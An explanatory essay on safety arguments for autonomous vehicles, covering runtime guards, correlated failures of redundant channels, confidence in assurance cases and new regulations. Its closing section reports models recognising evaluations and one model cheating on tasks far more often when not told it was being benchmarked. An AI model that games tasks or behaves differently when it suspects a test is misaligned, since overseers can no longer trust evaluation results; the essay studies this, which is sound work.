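Run-time checks can remove the need to verify even the backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the researchers proved that the overall design was safe. In such designs, the system adopts a new plan only if it passes a safety check, and otherwise continues with the last plan that passed. The evidence then has to cover the check and its model of the aircraft.

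### Guards that need no learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby divide guards by whether they need a learned component to perceive their surroundings. A guard that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace does not need one. A conventional navigation system locates the drone, and a conventional guidance system turns it back at the boundary. Engineers can verify both systems by established methods, even if the software that normally flies the drone is opaque.

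The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows that a guard can work in service. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the guard would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

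Designers can sometimes change the task so that such a guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that it doesn't need to recognise other traffic. A car on public roads can't be isolated this way, and without learned perception, its guard is likely to be something like a forward radar connected to the emergency brake.

Tests of automatic emergency braking give some idea of what such a guard could do, although some of these systems do use learned perception. In 2022 the American Automobile Association (AAA) published tests of four popular cars:

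| Situation | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, approached at 30 miles per hour | 17 of 20 |
| Stationary car ahead, approached at 40 miles per hour | 6 of 20 |
| Another car crossing at a junction | None |
| Turning left in front of an oncoming car | None |

Even when the cars hit the stationary target, they had usually slowed down a great deal. But 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second) is slower than the 20 metres per second in the braking example, and the junction results show that emergency braking covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. A collision guard also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as blocking an ambulance.

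### False alarms and crude interventions

A guard must also avoid intervening when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks for danger ten times a second and wrongly reports an emergency in one check in a million. The car will then brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Requiring several detections in a row would remove many false alarms, but at 20 metres per second, waiting half a second leaves the car 10 metres less in which to stop. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers had made their test car wait a full second to reduce false alarms.

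If a guard raises too many false alarms, its users may switch it off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would have acted by then.

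A false alarm can also be dangerous. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a data fault, and a proof that its code was correct would not have revealed this.

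Bloomfield and Rushby propose keeping the crude guard but making it act rarely. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the running plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as the last resort. A car could have a similar middle layer that uses learned perception. If the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box, it may prepare to drive over the object, and the emergency guard will then brake hard. A cautious middle layer could change lanes earlier. The safety argument would rely on the emergency guard to prevent the collision and on the middle layer only to make hard braking uncommon.

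They also propose several emergency guards for different conditions, such as radar with full braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. Using several guards might reduce both late detections and false alarms, but engineers would need good evidence that the car can detect which conditions it is in.

### Guards that share the network's view of the road

A more capable guard needs the positions of other road users, which in practice requires learned perception. For example, Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for calculating the distances a car must keep from the road users around it. Engineers can verify the rules, but the positions come from the car's perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

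Suppose the braking car's network gives a dangerous command in 1 of every 100 emergencies, and its perception system misses the vehicle ahead in 1 of every 1,000 (both figures are invented). A perfect guard that uses the same perception system eliminates the dangerous commands but does nothing about the missed vehicles, so the car still fails in at least 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. The guard brings a tenfold improvement, but any further gain has to come from better perception.

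The guard could have its own sensors and a simpler task. To plan a path, the main system needs to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and predict what each will do. A guard could just detect that something is there and keep the car well away from it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that this simpler perception system would be more trustworthy, but think it is hard to provide credible evidence for that. The outputs of the two systems will also sometimes conflict, which creates more false alarms. The benefit of a second perception system depends on how often both miss the same object.

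### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But suppose 1% of situations are hard, perhaps because of low sun. Each channel fails in 1% of the hard situations, independently of the other, and never fails in the rest. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), 100 times as often as in the first case.

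In every row of this table, each channel fails once in 10,000 demands overall:

| Share of situations that are hard | Each channel's failure rate in hard situations | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | Every time | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second channel provides no benefit at all.

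Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this in general form. Let *θ*(*x*) be the difficulty of situation *x*, meaning the chance that a program fails on *x* if we pick it at random from all those that developers might have written for the task. The average of *θ* over the operational profile, written E[*θ*], is the failure probability of one program. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)², so

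P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty across situations, which is zero only if every situation is equally hard. In the example with 1% hard situations, the first term is one in 100 million, which is 1% of joint failures, and the variance accounts for the other 99%. Using separate teams is therefore not enough to make failures independent.

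If the two channels use different methods, each has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels. It can also be negative, for example if radar works best in the conditions where cameras do worst, and the two can then fail together less often than independence would predict. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor, but as Littlewood and Rushby point out, engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

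### Evidence on shared errors

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They had 27 programmers at two universities write programs from the same specification, then ran every program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and most of the others succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 130 expected if failures were independent.

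Redundancy still helped a great deal. Based on the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three would have failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million, so multiplying the individual failure rates would have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

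*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found two causes of overlapping failures. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem. Others had made quite different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Hiring programmers who think differently might reduce the first kind of overlap but would help less with the second.

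Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to experiment with many versions of the same program. Whether this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

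The figure comes from language models, so it doesn't apply to a camera and a radar, which measure different physical quantities. It is more relevant to two networks that interpret the same camera images after training on similar data. Combining several perception networks generally improves reliability, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, but nobody has a good way to show how much it does so in a particular car.

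### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it has no faults. It was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and far simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults at all.

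Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, so a failure requires that A fails and that B is imperfect. As a precaution, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, and it provides no information about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

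P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

*p*_A is A's probability of failure on demand, and *p*_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails in 1 of every 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails in at most 1 of every 100,000 demands. The bound doesn't require an estimate of how often the two channels fail together, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

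The result depends on several conditions:

- B must be perfect with respect to what safety requires. A proof that it meets its specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
- Either channel must be able to make the system safe on its own. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't simply stop in mid-flight.
- *p*_A and *p*_B must be known. In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and a single doubt, such as whether the developers understood the requirements, can raise both estimates at once.

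To allow for such doubts, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that some common fault defeats both channels. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B, where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the result in the example to 2 in 100,000. Improving either channel can then remove at most half of the remaining risk. They also cite a later result that allows for dependence between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels without using *C*. Under that result, an assessor who is 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

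B must be simple enough to support a claim that it is perfect. A single failure in testing disproves that claim. For simple software that has been thoroughly formally verified, Littlewood and Rushby consider a *p*_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, though they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. A learned component is poorly suited to be B because it has no complete specification, but it can serve as A if engineers can estimate its failure rate.

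A guard that monitors a learned controller can fit this scheme, with an extra term for anything the two share. In the earlier example, the network gives a dangerous command in 1 of every 100 emergencies. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard's logic is imperfect, the product of the two probabilities is 1 in 100,000. But the guard and the network use the same perception system, which misses the vehicle ahead in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. This raises the total to 1.01 in 1,000, almost all of it from perception. This scheme is therefore much more useful for a drone with a virtual fence than for a car on a city street.

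### Mobileye's separate sensing channels

Mobileye tries to reduce the perception term with redundancy. Its self-driving system has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each channel builds a complete picture of the road by itself, whereas many developers combine the data from all their sensors into one picture.

The company argues partly that redundancy reduces the testing needed. In 2017 its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua analysed a majority vote among three sensing systems. If each makes a dangerous error with probability *p*, and any two err together at most *c* times as often as independent systems would, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3*cp*². They calculated that a company could show an error rate of one in a billion by testing each system on the order of 100,000 examples,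 instead of testing the combined system on a billion.

They had physical reasons to expect a small *c*. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect separate channels to be safer than one, but weaker evidence for a particular value of *c*. In the example with 1% hard situations, *c* is 100. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the vote could be wrong 3 times in 100 million, or 30 times the target.

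Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can validate independence at these rates, since some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which another car hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Different sensors may not help in a situation that neither channel was trained or tested on. A supporter of Mobileye's approach can reply that the car often needs to know only that something solid is in the way, and lidar can detect that without recognising a person. This is persuasive for an obstacle directly ahead, but less so when the right response depends on what the object is, such as a person trapped under the car after it has stopped.

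The rule for combining the channels also affects how often the car misses objects or brakes for false alarms. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses an object only when both channels do, but it also brakes for a false alarm from either. If both channels must agree, the car brakes for fewer false alarms but misses more objects. A majority vote among three channels protects against both kinds of error, but it needs a third channel whose errors are also largely independent.

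Engineers can measure part of the overlap between the channels' failures. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and they collect 300 failures of the camera channel, which takes about 3 million hours of driving. If the other channel works all 300 times, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of camera failures. That supports a joint failure rate of at most about one per million hours. To support a rate of one per 100 million hours, they would need about 30,000 camera failures, or 300 million hours of driving, which is as much as they would need to test the combined system directly.

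Joint failures are also hard to count. When the channels disagree, the car can record the disagreement automatically, and an engineer can work out which channel was wrong. But if both channels miss the same pedestrian, their outputs match and the log contains nothing unusual. To find these failures, the company needs an independent check, such as an alert safety driver or a detailed human review of the recording.

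## How much confidence can a finished safety argument carry?

A finished safety argument for the braking car might conclude that the car fails to brake in time in at most one of every million emergencies. Anyone deciding whether to allow the car on the road also has to consider the chance that this conclusion is false, which the one-in-a-million figure does not include. The simulator may have been unrealistic, the tyre-grip figure may have been wrong, or the hazard list may have had a gap.

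### What one per cent of doubt does to a claim

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, combine the two in one formula. Let *y* be the claimed limit on the probability of failure, and *x* the assessor's doubt that the claim is true. The assessor has stated nothing else, so they take the worst case that fits those two numbers. If the claim is true, the system fails with probability *y*. If the claim is false, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

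(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For a claim of one in a million and a doubt of 1%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001, or almost exactly 1 in 100. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Making the claim stronger does not help unless the doubt also shrinks:

| Doubt about the claim | Claimed failure probability | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 |
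| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | Zero | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |

An assessor who needs a figure of 1 in 1,000 and has an argument for 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that argument. A figure of 1 in 100,000 requires confidence above 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues think experts are unlikely to express that much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

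The bound is very cautious, because a braking car with a mistake in its safety argument would probably still brake in most emergencies. If engineers could show that the true failure probability is at most 100 times the claimed one, the worst case in the example would drop from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million. Failure-free testing helps to show this, because a system that fails often would be unlikely to pass. But the limit of 100 needs its own justification, and some errors come close to the worst case. The error that destroyed Ariane 5, for example, would have destroyed the rocket on every flight along the same path.

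Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a real safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave a very high probability. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was about 1 in 100. This average determines the chance of failure on the next demand, and even a small chance that the failure rate is high raises it a great deal.

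Safety assessors often allow for this informally by claiming less than the evidence seems to support. For the primary protection system at Sizewell B, doubts about the software's development led assessors to accept a reliability claim ten times weaker.

### Can anyone calculate the confidence?

Doubts about component assertions accumulate in an argument built from them. If the top claim follows deductively from 20 independent claims, and an assessor is 99.9% confident in each, confidence in the top claim is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. By the formula above, the remaining 2% of doubt allows for a failure in 1 of every 50 demands. If the assessor is 95% confident in each claim, confidence in the top claim is only 36%.

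Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations for arguments whose steps are not all deductive. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent the claims as linked probabilities, six used theories that track belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense.

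They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without an example that they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for the test. Three of the changes they tried show the problem:

| Change to the argument | Calculated confidence before | Calculated confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence on 1 of 21 hazards becomes strongly unfavourable | 80% | 77% |
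| The analyst then merges 19 of the other hazards into one, with no change to the system or the evidence | 77% | 8% |
| In another technique, belief that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90% | 86% |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides bad evidence about the remaining one, but a car with excellent brakes and a broken distance sensor is far from safe. In the second row, the result depends on how the analyst happened to divide the hazards. With the third technique, someone who completely distrusts the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident that the system is safe.

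Another technique scored a hazard log on whether its checker was independent, whether staff had attended workshops, and whether information about their competence existed. The content of that information did not count, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could earn a top score.

The papers that proposed these methods gave little evidence that the methods work. One team tested its method on 31 students, but used the same data to set the method's parameters. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but that is only their opinion. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong. Newer methods that use only elementary bounds can avoid these counterexamples, but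 avoiding them is a much weaker test than comparing the methods' results with the later safety records of real systems.

### The Nimrod safety case

Arguments without numbers can fail too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed into a compartment where it touched a very hot air duct.

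BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards like this one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over the safety case with many hazards still open.

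Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and explain away the rest. She would rather have them look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one. The dangerous layout was decades old, so earlier methods of approval had missed it too. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the practice, but with shorter documents, called "risk cases", written by people who know the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

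If defenders blame every failure on poor execution, however, no accident could count against the method. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without safety cases, and there is very little evidence of that kind. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but the same reforms gave the industry a new regulator, so any later improvement is hard to credit to the safety cases alone. Graydon and Holloway note that a historical study would be difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

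Guidance for autonomous systems has an even shorter record. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published safety objectives for such systems after trying an earlier version on several projects. It said the theoretical case for the objectives was still much stronger than the practical one, and did not yet consider them "proven through use".

### Looking for reasons the argument could fail

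Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework is partly an attempt to counter confirmation bias. Its users search for and record defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument could fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't establish the claim, for example that the brake tests used the previous model of the car. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test car that failed to stop.

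For each defeater, the engineers can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept the doubt that remains. They may treat the top claim as justified once they have dealt with every known doubt and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

The earlier claim about the brakes would need 688 test stops in a row without a failure. A reviewer might ask whether the testers had restarted the count after a failure. Brakes that fail on 1% of stops would eventually produce such a run too, after about 100,000 stops on average. The engineers can remove this defeater by claiming instead that the 688 stops succeeded and that no other stops failed. They then need evidence for the new claim, such as a complete log from the test track.

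To measure how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend formulas such as

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. Take the earlier claim about braking in the wet, with some invented probabilities. Good results on a dry track might have a 95% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, which gives a weight of 0.03. On a wet track, the second figure might be 10%, and the weight rises to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually advise putting numbers on these probabilities, because simply asking how likely the result would be if the claim were false is often enough to reveal that the evidence is weak.

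They also suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the Nimrod, a countercase team could have started from the possibility of a fire and looked for places where fuel and heat might meet.

*CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, which describes a set of tools for Assurance 2.0, adds up the doubts about individual pieces of evidence so that assessors can find the weak parts of an argument. It does not use the total to decide whether to accept the system. That limit is sensible given Graydon and Holloway's results, but it means that the decision depends on people's judgement about which doubts are credible, and the record will not include defeaters that nobody thought of.

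### Checking the claims after release

Once the car is in service, its maker can test the argument against what happens on the road. Koopman recommends using safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose the argument claims that the camera misses the vehicle ahead in at most 1 of every 1,000 approaches. The fleet makes 50,000 approaches a week, and the software can find most misses afterwards because the camera usually detects the vehicle once it is closer. If the claim is true, there should be about 50 misses a week at most, and a week with 80 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks. After such a week, the company would know that something was wrong with the camera or with the conditions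 it had assumed, even though the radar and laser had prevented every crash.

Crash reports give this kind of warning only after something has gone wrong. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received 517 reports of alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of December 2025. An indicator for Waymo could have been how long its cars waited for remote staff to answer. A claim that nearly every car gets an answer within 30 seconds would have failed during the San Francisco power cut. It might also have failed on busy evenings before then, while there was still time to hire more staff or reduce the number of questions.

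In a 2022 article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, Adler and Klaes describe building parts of the safety argument into the system's software so that the system can check important claims and assumptions as it runs. The braking car, for example, could record how often snow blinds the laser and compare that with the figure in the fault tree.

Indicators can also reduce doubt about a claim. As with stepwise deployment, a period of good service gradually rules out the high failure rates that dominate the worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest raising a system's safety rating as this happens. An indicator is informative only if the company can detect the failures being counted, which is difficult when every sensor misses the same object.

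### When one component changes

Refinement lets engineers swap in a component with an equal or stronger contract and keep the reasoning above it. But they often have to redo more than the new component's own tests. For a retrained camera network in the braking car, the work might look like this:

| Part of the argument | After the camera network changes |
|---|---|
| Proof about the median, proof about the controller, brake tests | Keep |
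| Camera's error rate | Test again in every condition that the argument mentions |
| Share of camera errors that the run-time check catches | Measure again, because the new network may make different errors |
| How often the camera and radar fail together | Measure again |
| Simulated runs of the whole car | Repeat, except where proofs cover the result whatever the camera reports |
| List of hazards | Check for new interactions, such as a slower network that delays braking |
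| Thresholds of the safety performance indicators | Check that they still match the claims |

The third and fourth rows are easy to forget because they concern the check and the radar, which have not changed. Contracts help only if the argument also records which evidence depended on the old camera.

Engineers could never finish this process if a component kept changing while the car was driving. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, under the new United Nations rules for automated driving, a system cannot rely on learning that modifies it in real time. Manufacturers can still release updates, but each version stays fixed while engineers assess it.

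Regulators have to keep up with updates as well. In the United States, NHTSA can exempt vehicles from standards written for human drivers, such as rules about controls that a driverless car doesn't need. It used to set the conditions of an exemption once for a vehicle's whole life, but found this impractical for automated driving. Since June 2025 it has issued an initial authorisation covering what the system can do at the time, and it can change the authorisation as the system develops.

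### Who requires a safety argument

Safety cases for driverless cars used to be mostly voluntary, but that is changing:

| Rule or standard | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product, with independent assessment but no numerical target | Voluntary; third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO 26262 | A safety case covering faults in a car's electronics | An established industry standard |
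| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument for AI components in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a specification, one step short of a full standard |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 | A safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation, against safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers | Passed; in 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 for full implementation |
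| European Union Aviation Safety Agency's work on machine learning | Evidence about the data, the training and how well the component handles new inputs | Detailed specifications went out for consultation in November 2025 |
| Planned US rule on assessing automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99) | Repeatable tests of driving behaviour | No proposed rule yet |

ISO 26262 already provides for component assertions. A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a part built to assumed requirements before anyone knows which car it will go into. A radar maker might assume that the car will check the radar's readings against another sensor. The carmaker must then confirm that its design meets the assumption, or change the radar or the car. Nobody made this check when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's navigation unit.

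The UN rules are the biggest recent change. According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on the safety case, the management system and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026), which matters because many component assertions rest on simulated tests.

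Adoption in Geneva does not make the rules law everywhere, because each country has to put the Global Technical Regulation through its own rule-making process, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In Britain, the lawyer Ben Gardner expects the rules to help companies deploy automated vehicles (*UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The framework excludes assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. It therefore does not cover a human-driven car with automatic emergency braking.

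The rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected to this standard in the draft because it defined neither the human baseline nor a way to show that a system matches it. This is a fair objection, because an assessor who does not know the permitted failure rate cannot work out how much doubt is acceptable. But regulators would have no safety case to examine while they waited for an agreed figure, and a manufacturer can state and defend its own.

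The United States voted for the UN regulation, but under its own law a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer ensure that its vehicle complies. Whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement, so the planned rule centres on objective, practicable and repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies". Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the official plan, which also calls for metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. Those metrics could work much like safety performance indicators if NHTSA ties them to specific claims.

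NHTSA announced the start of this work in March 2026, and the July agenda still listed it at the pre-rule stage. Claims Journal reports that officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Sidley doubts they will. NHTSA has also withdrawn an earlier proposal for the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, a voluntary national scheme for evaluating these vehicles and giving the public more information about them.

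### What outsiders can see of Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published a good deal about how it builds its safety case. A 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues at the company sets the absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal and divides hazards into those from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Outsiders can judge from the paper whether the method is sensible. They can also check the company's crash record, because Waymo releases the data behind its comparisons and must report certain crashes to NHTSA.

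Waymo has not published its complete safety argument and evidence, so an outside engineer cannot look up the error rate it claims for detecting pedestrians in rain, the tests that support that rate, or the doubts the company accepted before a release. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has published the framework of claims for its safety case. Readers can look for missing claims, but they can't check most of the evidence.

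Companies have some good reasons to keep their safety cases secret. A full case would reveal trade secrets, and a list of known weaknesses could help someone interfere with the cars. An auditor could read the whole case under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the auditor's verdict. A company could publish more without giving away its designs. For example, it could publish the top few levels of claims, the threshold for each safety performance indicator, and a notice whenever a threshold is crossed. For the school-bus problem, that would have let outsiders see what Waymo had claimed about stopping for buses before the software update, and how soon afterwards it knew the claim was false.

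## Do these methods extend to general-purpose AI models and agents?

A robotaxi passenger might say, "Drop me by the entrance." To act on this, the car needs a component that interprets ordinary language, such as a large language model. This is a network that has learned from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task people describe to it. Companies also run these models as agents that write code, send messages and make payments with little supervision. Engineers can write contracts for such components, but both the assumption and the guarantee are harder to state than for a radar or a camera.

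### Contracts for a component that accepts any text

The radar's contract assumes that the vehicle ahead is at least 1.5 metres wide, which anyone can check with a tape measure. A language model's input is whatever the passenger says, plus any documents, web pages and messages it reads. The carmaker could assume that every request concerns the journey, but it isn't obvious whether "my mother's outside, can we hang on?" does. A guarantee that the car will stop at the right entrance is just as hard to check, because it depends on which entrance the passenger had in mind.

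*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training, and a different prompt can change its behaviour. A carmaker may also depend on a model that another company updates without notice, and the carmaker's test results could then describe a component that is no longer in the car.

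Natural language also makes it harder to connect components. A computer can confirm that a guarantee of "within 1 metre" satisfies an assumption of "within 2 metres". But suppose one agent writes "we're finished with last year's records", meaning they can be archived, and a second agent deletes them. No program can reliably determine whether such a message satisfies the second agent's assumption. The danger also depends on what the receiving component can do. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) points out that a response that is harmless as advice may have serious consequences when it directly starts a payment or changes a database.

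### When a model recognises a test

The earlier formulas for test runs assume that the runs are sampled from real use. A vehicle's image-recognition network gives the same output for the same image whether or not the drive is a test. A language model's input often describes its whole situation, so an artificial-looking task can reveal that it is a test, and the model may then respond differently than it would in real use.

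AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran on new models before release. One tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

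A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would in real use, but a cautious assessor might count only the other 4% of runs. After 10,000 runs without a violation, the 3/*n* rule would normally give an upper limit of 0.03% on the violation rate, at 95% confidence. If only 400 runs count, the limit rises to 0.75%. Even the higher limit assumes that those 400 runs resemble real use, and they may be unusual in some other way.

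The evidence on how much this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If real use resembles the task without the sentence, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

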